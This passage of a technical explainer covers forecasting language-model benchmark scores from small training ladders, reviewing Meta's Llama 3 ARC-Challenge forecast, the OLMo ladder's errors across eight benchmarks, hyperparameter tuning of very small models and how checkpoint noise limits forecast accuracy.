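Including older models assumes that they lie on the same curve as the new ones, although Meta trained Llama 2 with a different tokenizer and data mix. Measuring loss per character, like measuring bits per byte, corrects for most of the tokenizer difference. The correction is large because the Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 for Llama 2.

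The method does not correct for the difference in data. Because task loss leaves out the wrong options, the two families could differ in accuracy at the same loss. If training on the Llama 3 data made models better at rejecting wrong options, the Llama 2 points would lie below the new models' curve and lower the forecast.

The evidence for a shared curve mostly comes from models that share a training recipe. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses training losses and benchmark scores taken from the published plots for the original LLaMA models. On six tests of question answering and everyday reasoning, most points for the four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, fall on the same trend, but early in training the 65B model did worse than smaller models at the same loss. This supports using one curve for different sizes within a family,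 but Meta needed the curve to hold across two families. Xu and colleagues consider inconsistency between loss and performance a fundamental limitation of forecasting through loss.

Later benchmark forecasts, made for the open Delphi suite, also use a two-step regression, and the second step draws on other developers' models, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one model in the suite.

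### How close the forecast came

Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and reports that it "only slightly underestimates" the flagship's final performance. It doesn't give the predicted score as a number, an uncertainty range for it, or the error of either step. Elsewhere, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the flagship's base model scored 96.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 points either way, and that the post-trained model scored 96.9%.

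Meta describes the extrapolation as covering "over four orders of magnitude", but it is about 3.6 orders when measured from the largest ladder run. Step 2 extrapolated much less far, about 1.7 orders, because Llama 2 70B had about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute.

The main weakness of this test is that the flagship scored near the top of the scale, where a sigmoid is almost flat. The axes of Meta's plot suggest that accuracy rises from 30% to 96% as loss falls from 1.40 to 1.20. If accuracy follows a sigmoid between 25% and 100%, a 1% error in the predicted loss would move the forecast by nearly 7 points in the middle of the curve, but by only about 1 point at 96%. The same error in loss could have produced a much less accurate forecast on a harder benchmark.

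A simple guess would also have come fairly close. Someone who knew only that Llama 2 70B scored 85.3%, and guessed that the flagship would close half the gap to 100%, would have predicted 92.7%, about 3.5 points too low. Meta's forecast seems to have been closer, but without a published number it is hard to judge by how much. Small misses also matter more near 100%. A forecast of 94% would be only 2 points too low but would predict about 50% more wrong answers than the flagship gave.

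The flagship's training also departed from the ladder recipe. During the run, Meta raised the share of non-English text and mathematics, added more recent web pages and reduced data it had found to be of lower quality. Near the end, it gave more weight to very high-quality sources and averaged several checkpoints to produce the final model. The learning rate fell to 1% of its peak, compared with 10% in the ladder runs. Some of these changes were meant to improve benchmark scores, so they could explain why the forecast was slightly low. The older Llama 2 data or ordinary error in either curve could also explain it. One result is not enough to distinguish these causes, and errors in opposite directions may have cancelled.

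Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that errors from the two steps compound and make the final forecast less accurate. Meta's result does little to settle this, because it covers only one model, in a range where errors in predicted loss barely change the predicted accuracy.

ARC-Challenge is also the only benchmark for which Meta published such a forecast. Meta may have chosen it because the method worked well there, or just as an illustration. Meta published the forecast and the result together in July 2024, so outsiders cannot check which choices it had made before training. The result shows that a developer could get a useful estimate over a very large gap in compute, but one result is not enough to estimate the method's typical error. The OLMo team later produced more informative evidence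 by testing the approach on eight benchmarks.

### Choosing the data mix

Meta used similar forecasts to choose the mix of text in its training data. It trained several small models on each candidate mix and used them to predict how a large model trained on the same mix would perform. After comparing the predictions, it selected a new candidate, trained a larger model on it and tested that model on several key benchmarks. The final mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

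This use of a forecast is easier in one respect, because the developer only needs to rank the mixes. If every prediction is 3 points too low, the ranking stays the same. But the assumption of a shared curve matters more here. If all mixes follow one curve from task loss to accuracy, a lower task loss always means a higher score, so for any single benchmark step 2 does not change the ranking from step 1. Step 2 helps only in weighing a gain on one benchmark against a drop on another. If each mix has its own curve, the ranking by loss can be wrong, and a sigmoid fitted to models trained on another mix will not correct it.

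Training a larger model on the selected data mix guards against choosing a bad one, but Meta can't tell from that model whether a poor forecast led it to reject a better mix. Meta doesn't report how often its predicted rankings of mixes were right.

Meta found it inefficient to run scaling-law experiments on every small specialised dataset. Instead, it took an 8B model halfway through its training and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mix, while lowering the learning rate to zero. Meta then judged the dataset's value from the resulting model.

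## The OLMo ladder: eight benchmarks forecast from sixteen small models

Meta published a forecast for one benchmark and left out the numbers. Bhagia and colleagues, many of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), forecast eight benchmarks for two models. They also published the constants of their fitted curves and the errors of each step, so readers can trace a bad forecast to its cause.

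The forecasts for the two target models, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, apply to the end of the main pretraining stage, before a shorter second stage.

### The ladder and its targets

The ladder has four model sizes. The researchers trained each size from scratch four times, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, which they label 1×, 2×, 5× and 10×.

| Parameters | Tokens at 1× | Tokens at 10× | Share of the ladder's compute |
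|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 38 billion | 1.5% |
| 370 million | 7.4 billion | 74 billion | 6% |
| 760 million | 15 billion | 152 billion | 24% |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 256 billion | 69% |

The sixteen runs used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs in total, which is 3.2% of the compute used for the 7B target and 1.3% of that used for the 13B target. The largest run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. The 7B target used roughly 80 times that and the 13B target roughly 200 times, which is a long extrapolation, though far shorter than Meta's.

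The targets were also more heavily over-trained than any model in the ladder. The 7B model trained on 3.95 trillion tokens, or about 570 per parameter, and the 13B model on 5 trillion, or about 380. The forecast therefore extrapolated in both model size and tokens per parameter.

Each ladder run had its own schedule, in which the learning rate fell along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak by the end of the run. The ladder needs sixteen runs, instead of checkpoints from four long ones, because a mid-run checkpoint's learning rate is still high, which gives it a higher loss than a finished run on the same number of tokens. The 7B target's learning rate was also still high when Ai2 stopped training at 3.9 trillion tokens, since the schedule was planned for 5 trillion. Bhagia and colleagues therefore trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to 10% of its peak.

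The 13B model's training settings matched the ladder's less closely than the 7B model's did. The researchers derived the ladder's settings from the 7B model's, using a rule that lowers the peak learning rate as models grow, from 9.7 × 10^−4 at 190 million parameters to 5.2 × 10^−4 at 1.3 billion. The 13B model's peak learning rate was 9 × 10^−4, compared with 3 × 10^−4 for the 7B model.

### Step 1: five constants from sixteen losses

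The middle variable is task loss in bits per byte. For each benchmark, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the five constants of the loss law to sixteen losses, one for each ladder model, after averaging each model's last five checkpoints to reduce noise. They minimised the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that one odd run cannot dominate the fit. For MMLU the result was

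L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

A close fit to the ladder models did not guarantee a good forecast for the target models. The fitted laws had an average error of only 0.2% to 1.2% on the ladder models' own losses, depending on the benchmark. On the target models, the average error across benchmarks was 5.2% at 7B and 6.6% at 13B.

### Step 2: four constants from about 1,400 checkpoints

For the sigmoid, the researchers also used intermediate checkpoints, saved every 200 to 1,000 training steps, which gave them about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy. They made three adjustments before fitting:

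1. They smoothed both loss and accuracy with a moving average over five checkpoints.
2. They discarded the first tenth of each run, where the scores were especially noisy.
3. They added one artificial point, with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%.

The MMLU curve, written in the same form as the invented example earlier, is

accuracy = 26 + 74 / (1 + exp(4.83 × (L − 0.62)))

The artificial point compensates for how little information small models give about where accuracy levels off. A model with zero loss would score 100% by definition, because it gives every right answer a probability of 1. But real models are far from zero loss, and their accuracy could stop rising well before they reach it, for example because some questions have wrong answer keys. All eight fitted curves have an upper limit of 99% or 100%, so the method in effect assumes that scaling can eventually solve every question.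 This assumption made little difference for targets that scored between 47% and 88%.

On each of the eight benchmarks, intermediate and final checkpoints from all the ladder models fell close to a single curve, with a mean fitting error between 0.4% and 2.6%. Xu and colleagues had seen models of different sizes score differently at the same loss, but they used general training loss and harder tasks. Although the errors here were small, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes fitting the sigmoid as sensitive to the optimiser's starting values and settings.

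### The errors by benchmark

Bhagia and colleagues began with the ten benchmarks in OLMES and dropped two, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the ladder models' accuracy on them did not rise steadily with scale. A forecaster could have made that decision before training the target model. Bhagia's team scored the remaining eight by ranked classification, with five solved examples in each prompt.

The percentages in the table are relative errors for the 7B model, with step 2 tested on that model's measured loss. The last two columns give the chained error in percentage points.

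| Benchmark | Questions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Chained | 7B, points | 13B, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
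| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | | 5.2% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Bhagia and colleagues count the first four benchmarks as forecast within 2 points, although the error for HellaSwag at 13B is slightly larger. Forecasts for the other four missed by 6.9 points on average.

A small prediction error is better evidence for the method when the score rose a lot between the largest ladder model and the 7B target. The published noise figures imply that the largest ladder model scored roughly 77% on PIQA, and the 7B target scored about 81%, so predicting no improvement would have been only about 4 points off. Scores rose more on HellaSwag, from about 64% to 82%, and on MMLU, from about 36% to 49%, so the errors of 1.2 and 0.6 points there are much better evidence.

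The Social IQa forecast was accurate partly because two errors largely cancelled. Step 1 overestimated the 7B model's loss by 4.3%, which lowered the accuracy forecast by about 4 points on the fitted sigmoid. But the sigmoid was nearly 3 points too high at the model's actual loss, so the chained error was only 1.2 points. There is no reason to expect such errors to cancel for the next model.

The OpenBookQA forecast failed in step 2. The loss forecast was good, but the sigmoid predicted too low an accuracy even from the measured loss. The largest ladder model scored only about 38%, and Bhagia and colleagues say the small models did not show how steeply the curve would rise.

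### Why ARC failed and CommonsenseQA did not

On both ARC benchmarks, step 1 overestimated the loss and step 2 underestimated the accuracy, so the two errors added up. For ARC-Challenge at 7B, step 1 overestimated a loss of about 0.75 by 7%, or roughly 0.05. The sigmoid falls by about 115 percentage points per unit of loss there, so this error lowered the predicted accuracy by nearly 6 points. The sigmoid's own error lowered it by almost 5 more.

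The fitted constants may explain why the loss forecast was too high. For ARC-Challenge, the term for model size is 702,975/N^0.79, and its exponent is much larger than the 0.23 for MMLU or the 0.35 in the refitted Chinchilla law. The term falls from 0.20 at 190 million parameters to 0.045 at 1.3 billion, so under this law, increasing model size further could lower the loss by at most another 0.045. The corresponding limit for MMLU is about 0.31.

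The problem is even clearer on ARC-Easy, where the fitted loss floor is 0.56, but the predicted loss and its 13.3% error imply that the 7B model reached about 0.53. The fitted law cannot predict a loss that low at any amount of compute.

Sixteen losses from models within a sevenfold range of sizes can't determine five constants precisely. A steep exponent with a high floor may fit the ladder about as well as a gentle exponent with a low floor, and their predictions differ clearly only at larger scales. Noise between checkpoints, which Bhagia and colleagues give as a likely reason for the poor ARC forecasts, makes the wrong combination more likely. A steep exponent isn't always wrong, though, since OpenBookQA's is 0.69 and its loss forecast was off by only 1.3%.

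CommonsenseQA had a loss error of 11.7%, nearly as bad as ARC-Easy's, but the chained forecast missed by only 3.1 points because the CommonsenseQA sigmoid is shallow. Its steepness constant is 2.21, against 5.91 for ARC-Challenge, and near the 7B model's loss, predicted accuracy falls by only about 40 points per unit of loss. The loss error of roughly 0.09 therefore moved the forecast by less than 4 points. On the ARC-Challenge curve, the same error would have moved it by about 10 points. CommonsenseQA's step 2 error of 1.0% is unaffected by the bad loss forecast because that test uses the measured loss.

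So no single standard of accuracy for step 1 suits every benchmark. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the opposite case in a test on a later ladder. The sigmoid fitted well, but the target was close to the curve's steepest point, so even small errors in bits per byte made the accuracy forecast poor.

### Task loss, wrong answers or general text

Because task loss leaves out the wrong options, Bhagia and colleagues also tried a middle variable that includes them, which they call task cross-entropy. For a question whose options have losses L₁, L₂ and so on, it is

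task cross-entropy = L_right + ln(exp(−L₁) + exp(−L₂) + …)

This is the loss on the right answer after the options' scores are converted into probabilities that sum to one. Step 2 used a different curve for this loss because accuracy rose almost in a straight line as it fell.

The third candidate was general validation loss on C4, the web text that Gadre and colleagues used. The table gives the chained errors in points, first for the 7B model and then for the 13B model.

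| Benchmark | Task loss | Task cross-entropy | C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 / 0.3 | 9.0 / 10.4 | 1.1 / 2.6 |
| PIQA | 0.8 / 0.9 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 / 2.1 | 5.9 / 8.7 | 3.7 / 4.7 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 / 1.7 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 3.7 / 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 / 3.5 | 1.9 / 2.0 | 4.2 / 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 / 3.7 | 3.5 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 / 10.0 | 4.5 / 5.4 | 1.0 / 1.7 |
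| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 / 11.1 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 0.9 / 2.5 |
| Average | 3.8 / 4.2 | 5.1 / 5.3 | 2.0 / 3.5 |

Counting the wrong answers reduced the average relative error in step 2 from 3.6% to 2.75% when the measured value was the input. But the chained forecasts got worse, because task cross-entropy covers a very narrow range. On PIQA, it is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that scores 83%. A 0.6% error in step 1 for the 13B model became a 2.9% error in accuracy. The loss law also fitted task cross-entropy less well, and its errors varied systematically with run length. Bhagia and colleagues take this as a sign that the formula may not hold at much larger scales.

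C4 loss had the lowest average error for both the 7B and 13B targets. Bhagia and colleagues write in one caption that it gives higher errors overall, but this doesn't match their benchmark-by-benchmark figures. The advantage of C4 loss comes almost entirely from the two ARC benchmarks. On the other six, task loss missed by an average of 2.0 points for each target, while C4 loss missed by 2.4 points for 7B and 3.9 for 13B. The C4 forecasts were worse for 13B than for 7B on all eight benchmarks. Step 1 underestimated C4 loss by 2.0% for 7B and 3.8% for 13B, and if that gap keeps widening, C4 loss would be a poor choice for a much larger model.

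The researchers kept task loss for their main method because it did best on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. But they chose it by comparing errors on the two target models, which a developer can't do before training the target. The MMLU errors of 0.6 and 0.3 points are therefore probably somewhat lower than the method would achieve on a new model. The two targets also aren't independent tests, since Ai2 trained both on the same data mix and their errors on each benchmark are similar.

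### Compute as the only input, and a forecast in one step

Meta had predicted task loss from compute alone. Bhagia and colleagues tried this with L = E + A/C^α, which has three constants instead of five. In principle, this formula should do worse on over-trained targets like these.

With compute alone, the loss error for the 7B model rose from 1.3% to 4.3% on MMLU and from 0.3% to 2.1% on HellaSwag. It fell from 7.0% to 2.4% on ARC-Challenge and from 13.3% to 5.3% on ARC-Easy, and the average error over all eight benchmarks was slightly lower. This supports the explanation of the ARC failures given above, because fitting fewer constants leaves less room to attribute the improvement to the wrong cause. Keeping N and D separate helps when the losses have little enough noise to determine both effects.

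The researchers also tested whether the middle variable is necessary. They put the loss law inside the sigmoid to get a single formula, with seven constants, that predicts accuracy from N and D. This fit can use only the sixteen finished models, because the 1,400 intermediate checkpoints have unfinished learning-rate schedules. On CommonsenseQA, the fit failed and produced a curve that did not depend on model size.

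Elsewhere, the one-step and two-step fits differed less than that failure suggests. For the 7B model, the one-step fit had a higher relative error than the two-step fit on four benchmarks, including MMLU (5.6% against 1.3%) and ARC-Challenge (21.7% against 16.9%), and a lower one on the other four. Its relative error on HellaSwag was 0.5%. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple later had more success with a one-step law.

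### Forecasting the lettered format

All these forecasts are for ranked classification. Every ladder model was too small to give a useful signal in the lettered format, so Bhagia and colleagues fitted step 2 for that format to early checkpoints of the target models.

During training, lettered accuracy stayed at chance, then rose abruptly, then improved steadily. For each model, the abrupt rise came at the same point on every benchmark, after about 70,000 steps (290 billion tokens) for the 7B model and 20,000 steps (170 billion tokens) for the 13B model. This suggests that the models were learning the format and not the subject matter. No sigmoid could describe all three phases, and the two models did not share a curve, so the researchers fitted each one separately, using only the steady phase.

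The chained forecasts for MMLU were then within 0.3 and 0.4 points. But the checkpoints came from as late as halfway through the 7B model's training and a quarter of the way through the 13B model's, when a developer has already spent much of the money that forecasting was meant to save.

### Designing a ladder

To find out how much compute a ladder needs, Bhagia and colleagues removed the models that used the most compute and repeated the forecasts for the 7B target. With a ladder using 0.1% of the target's compute, the relative error on MMLU was about 12%, or 6 points. The full ladder used 3.2% of the target's compute and reduced the error to 1.3%. The ARC forecasts got slightly better with less compute, a further hint that the fit was unstable there.

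Adding larger models to the ladder improved the forecasts more than adding longer runs did. Errors on most benchmarks fell as the researchers added the 760-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models, but adding the 5× and 10× runs made little difference. The 10× runs account for 56% of the ladder's compute, so a developer with a fixed compute budget could drop some of them and train a larger model instead. Some variation in tokens per parameter is still needed to estimate the effect of data, and Bhagia and colleagues advise training beyond 1×. They also recommend measuring the noise on each benchmark with the largest ladder model that a developer can train before trusting a forecast.

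Ai2's current software for building ladders, OLMo-core's *model_ladder*, offers a schedule that trains each model size once and gets results at several training lengths. The run is divided into stages that end at power-of-two multiples of 20 tokens per parameter. The learning rate stays high for most of each stage and falls towards the end. One run to 8× also gives results at 1×, 2× and 4×, using 8 units of compute instead of the 15 that separate runs would need. However, the later results come from a model whose learning rate has already fallen and risen again, so they match a target trained with a single smooth decline less exactly.

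For its next models, Ai2 put much of its effort into improving the benchmarks used to judge small models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes grouping benchmarks by ability, using substitute measures for small models, and enlarging or removing noisy tests. Ai2 developed the training recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters, then applied it to a 32-billion-parameter model.

### How small can the ladder models be?

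Very small models take little compute to train, because compute grows with the square of model size when tokens grow in proportion. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. But many researchers have concluded that models below about 100 million parameters give unreliable scaling laws. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace much of this unreliability to poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training.

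They trained models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, fitted the usual loss law to them, and tested it on models with up to 268 million. At each size they drew random combinations of seven settings, including the learning rate, the batch size and the length of the warm-up, and kept the best result. The number of combinations made all the difference:

| Combinations tried per size | Result |
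|---|---|
| 4 | no visible scaling law |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | a visible law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | an accurate law |

Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, four random tries would all miss that range 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% of the time at the larger. With sixteen tries, the chance of missing it falls to 27% at 4 million parameters and almost zero at 134 million.

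Lourie and colleagues attribute the change to the number of settings that matter independently, γ, which they estimate from the distribution of losses near the best one. Ignoring random variation between runs, the gap between the best of M random tries and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Quadrupling the number of tries therefore halves the gap when γ = 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth when γ = 1. In their experiments, γ fell towards 1 as the models grew.

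Other decisions mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training was the most valuable refinement. It reduced the squared error on the test models by 98%, which supports the care Bhagia and colleagues took with their schedules, but a rough law was visible even without it.

Trying 256 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes takes only about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 3% of the OLMo ladder's compute. The compute saved should go to the smallest and largest sizes, where errors change the forecast most. Lourie and colleagues derive the effect of an error at each size for a simple power law. With four sizes, each double the last, and a target three doublings above the largest, a measured loss that is 1% too high at the largest size raises the forecast by 1.6%. The same error at the smallest size lowers the forecast by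 1.1%, and at the second-smallest size it changes the forecast by only 0.2%. Poor tuning of the smallest model therefore makes the fitted curve too steep and the predicted loss at the target too low.

The OLMo ladder has nearly this layout, and Bhagia and colleagues set its hyperparameters by rule instead of searching at each model size. Poor tuning of the smallest models could explain why step 1 underestimated the losses on C4 and CommonsenseQA, but not why it overestimated the loss on ARC. The ladder's smallest models have 190 million parameters and should also be much easier to tune than the ones for which Lourie and colleagues needed hundreds of tries.

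Very small models have limits that tuning cannot remove. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but had widely different floors, and the floor increasingly determines the forecast as the target gets larger. This affected their comparison of two places to put the normalisation layers in a model. The design that did worse at small scale would eventually overtake the other if each had its own floor, but would never do so if they shared one.

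Their laws also forecast only general validation loss. They argue that this is enough to compare model designs, because models trained on the same data have about the same abilities at the same loss. A loss forecast is not enough to compare datasets, because changing the data changes the relationship between loss and ability. It is also not enough to forecast a benchmark score, because models with at most 34 million parameters would be near chance on most benchmarks.

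## Signal and Noise: how benchmark noise limits a forecast

A model's benchmark score changes from one checkpoint to the next, even at the end of training, when the model is hardly improving. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. Nobody can forecast where in that range the final score will land. Heineman and colleagues measured this noise on 30 benchmarks and tested how it affects the use of small models to choose training data and to forecast a large model's score.

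### Signal, noise and their ratio

Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last n checkpoints, relative to their mean. Signal is the largest gap between any two models in a group with similar training compute, relative to the group's mean:

noise = standard deviation of the last n scores / mean of those scores

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

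Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare accuracy with measures on other scales, such as bits per byte.

CommonsenseQA and MMLU show why both signal and noise matter. In a group of 25 models that differ only in their training data, the signal was similar on the two benchmarks, at 0.056 and 0.054. The noise was 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, which gives signal-to-noise ratios of 5.6 and 13.5. If the average score is 50% on both, the best and worst models are about 2.8 points apart on either benchmark, but a model's score typically varies between checkpoints by 0.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.2 on MMLU. If two models truly differ by half a point and this variation follows a normal distribution, comparing one checkpoint of each picks the worse model 24% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 4% of the time on MMLU.

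The ratio also depends on model size. On Social IQa, it was 8.7 for models with the compute of OLMo 2 1B but only 1.9 at the compute of OLMo 2 32B, where strong models all score about the same. On Minerva MATH 500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.9 at the smallest size to 4.5 at 7 billion parameters. A benchmark that works well for a ladder may therefore be of little use for comparing the large models the developer cares about.

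### Checkpoint noise as a stand-in for other noise

Two runs of the same recipe also end with different scores if they start from different random parameters or are trained on the same text in a different order. Measuring that variation takes several complete training runs, which are too expensive for a large model, whereas measuring checkpoint noise takes only extra evaluations of a single run.

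Heineman and colleagues tested whether noise over the last checkpoints could replace measures of noise that take more compute. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different random starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, noise over the last checkpoints closely tracked the variation between starting points (R² = 0.82), the variation between data orders (R² = 0.86), and the fluctuation over a whole training run (R² = 0.95).

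A benchmark whose scores vary widely between checkpoints of one training run usually also has scores that vary widely between runs. But the two kinds of noise can be highly correlated without being equally large, so a developer who reports checkpoint noise as the total uncertainty may understate it. Five checkpoints give a rough estimate of checkpoint noise, and getting within 20% of the true value takes about 20 on most benchmarks.

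### The ratio and the choice of training data

The first of the study's two main findings is about ranking training sets. A developer choosing between two sets can train a small model on each and pick the set whose model scores higher. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which this choice matches the choice from training a large model on each. Random guessing gets 50%.

Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how 25 training sets would rank at 1 billion. Across the OLMES benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, but neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy. HellaSwag, for example, has little noise, but the models' scores on it are close together. Scores on ARC-Challenge are spread out but noisy.

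The researchers picked their definition of signal from more than 20 candidates because it gave the highest correlation. Choosing this way would normally make the result look too good, but it hardly matters here, because replacing the largest gap with the relative standard deviation of the models' scores changes R² only from 0.569 to 0.566.

### Target noise and the error of two-stage forecasts

The second finding relates the two-stage method's error to noise alone. Heineman and colleagues fitted the curves from the OLMo ladder, forecast OLMo 2 13B's performance on 30 benchmarks, and measured noise over that model's last 30 checkpoints. Noisier benchmarks had larger relative errors. The correlation was 0.65, so differences in noise account for about 43% of the variation in error.

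Noise doesn't directly cause all of that. On GSM Symbolic P1, a harder variant of GSM8K, the forecast missed by more than 170% of the target's score, while the noise was only 7%. A more likely cause is that small models solve almost none of these problems, so the ladder has little to extrapolate from. The target also scored only about 15%, and dividing by a low score makes both the noise and the relative error larger.

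A developer can't measure the target model's noise before training the model, so Bhagia and colleagues measured noise over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, the noise in that model's task loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the 7B model's step 2 error and 0.86 with the 13B model's. However, the 7B result depends heavily on Winogrande, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without Winogrande, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33. Measuring noise on the ladder can identify a benchmark that can't be predicted well, but it is a weak guide to the errors on the others.

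Heineman and colleagues also question averaging over many tasks, which Gadre and colleagues did because single tasks were too hard to predict. TriviaQA and Jeopardy, another set of trivia questions, had less noise and smaller forecast errors than the multi-task averages, which can pick up noise from their noisiest tasks.

### Why target noise sets a floor

Even a forecaster who knew the exact level around which the target's score fluctuates would miss the final checkpoint's score by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, assuming the fluctuations are normal. An error smaller than this on a single target is partly luck, and it can't show that one forecasting method is better than another.

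The forecasts for four benchmarks all had errors of about 2–3%, but the noise of the 13B target differed widely:

| Benchmark | Noise of the target |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.2% |
| MMLU | 0.6% |
| Social IQa | 1.2% |
| MBPP+ (programming exercises) | 5.6% |

On TriviaQA, the error is at least ten times the noise, so nearly all of it must come from the fitted curves. On MBPP+, the error is only half the noise, so one target model isn't enough to tell whether the forecast is excellent or is off by 8%, with noise in the checkpoint's score hiding the error by chance.

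The same reasoning applies to some of the OLMo ladder's best results. With task cross-entropy as the middle variable, the OpenBookQA forecast for the 13B model missed by only 0.1 points. The model's noise on that benchmark is about 2% of its score, or nearly one point, so the error was that small mostly by chance. Averaging the model's last few checkpoints reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs, which a developer with one run can't average out.

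### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked. If they are independent, an accuracy of p on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The table shows this error at 50% accuracy alongside the checkpoint noise in accuracy that Bhagia and colleagues measured on their largest ladder model, both in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sampling error | Checkpoint noise |
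|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The usual formula underestimates this error when questions come in clusters, such as several about one passage, because a model that misunderstands the passage tends to miss them all. In Miller's calculations for two popular benchmarks, allowing for clusters could more than triple the standard error.

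Sampling error is larger than checkpoint noise because successive checkpoints answer the same questions, mostly in the same way. The ladder models and the target model are also tested on the same questions, so only part of the sampling error affects a forecast of the score on that test. The full error applies when a developer treats the score as a measure of general ability. A forecast within 1 point on OpenBookQA is weak evidence that the model would do equally well on 500 new questions of the same kind.

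Adding more questions to a benchmark helps less than the formula suggests. When Heineman and colleagues tested random subsets of six benchmarks, reliability improved up to about 1,000 questions, but some benchmarks gained little after that. They also used a tool called AutoBencher to generate a test of over 30,000 questions with a language model. This test had more checkpoint noise than a 300-question subset of ARC-Easy, so the quality of the questions evidently matters too.

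### Averaging checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues tried three ways of improving the signal-to-noise ratio. The simplest is to replace a model's final score with the average over its last five checkpoints. Averaging raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when they used models with 60 million parameters to rank training sets by bits per byte, averaged over all 30 benchmarks. On single benchmarks, decision accuracy mostly changed by less than a point, and on a few it fell slightly.

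Averaging the ladder models' checkpoints also reduced the forecast error for the 13B model on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The error fell from 7.5 points to 3.9 on GSM8K but rose slightly on MMLU, from 1.68 to 1.74. On ARC-Challenge it stayed at 8.4 points, about nine times the target model's noise. Bhagia and colleagues had suspected that noise caused their poor ARC forecasts, but since averaging did not reduce the error, variation between the last checkpoints is unlikely to be the main cause.

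### Dropping noisy subtasks

Some of MMLU's 57 subjects separate good models from bad ones much better than others. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the best. The top 16 had a higher ratio than the full benchmark, and using only those subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. For AutoBencher, using only the best six subtasks raised it by 5 points. The researchers chose these subsets using results from the same models on which they report the gains, so gains on new models may be smaller.

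*Signal and Noise* suggests that a low signal-to-noise ratio may indicate faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten are also among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But about seven would be there by chance alone, so this is weak evidence.

Dropping subtasks also changes what the developer is forecasting. A good prediction for 16 subjects is useful for choosing between training sets, but it isn't a prediction of the full MMLU score that readers will compare with other models' scores.

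### Scoring in bits per byte

The largest gains came from replacing the usual score with bits per byte on the correct answer, which the OLMo ladder also uses as task loss. Each pair below lists the number for the usual score first, then the number for bits per byte. Decision accuracy is for models with 150 million parameters, and the forecast error is relative.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Forecast error |
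|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 / 7.0 | 46% / 77% | 38.6% / 5.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 / 41.8 | 68% / 95% | 23.6% / 1.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 / 44.8 | 83% / 95% | 9.7% / 2.1% |
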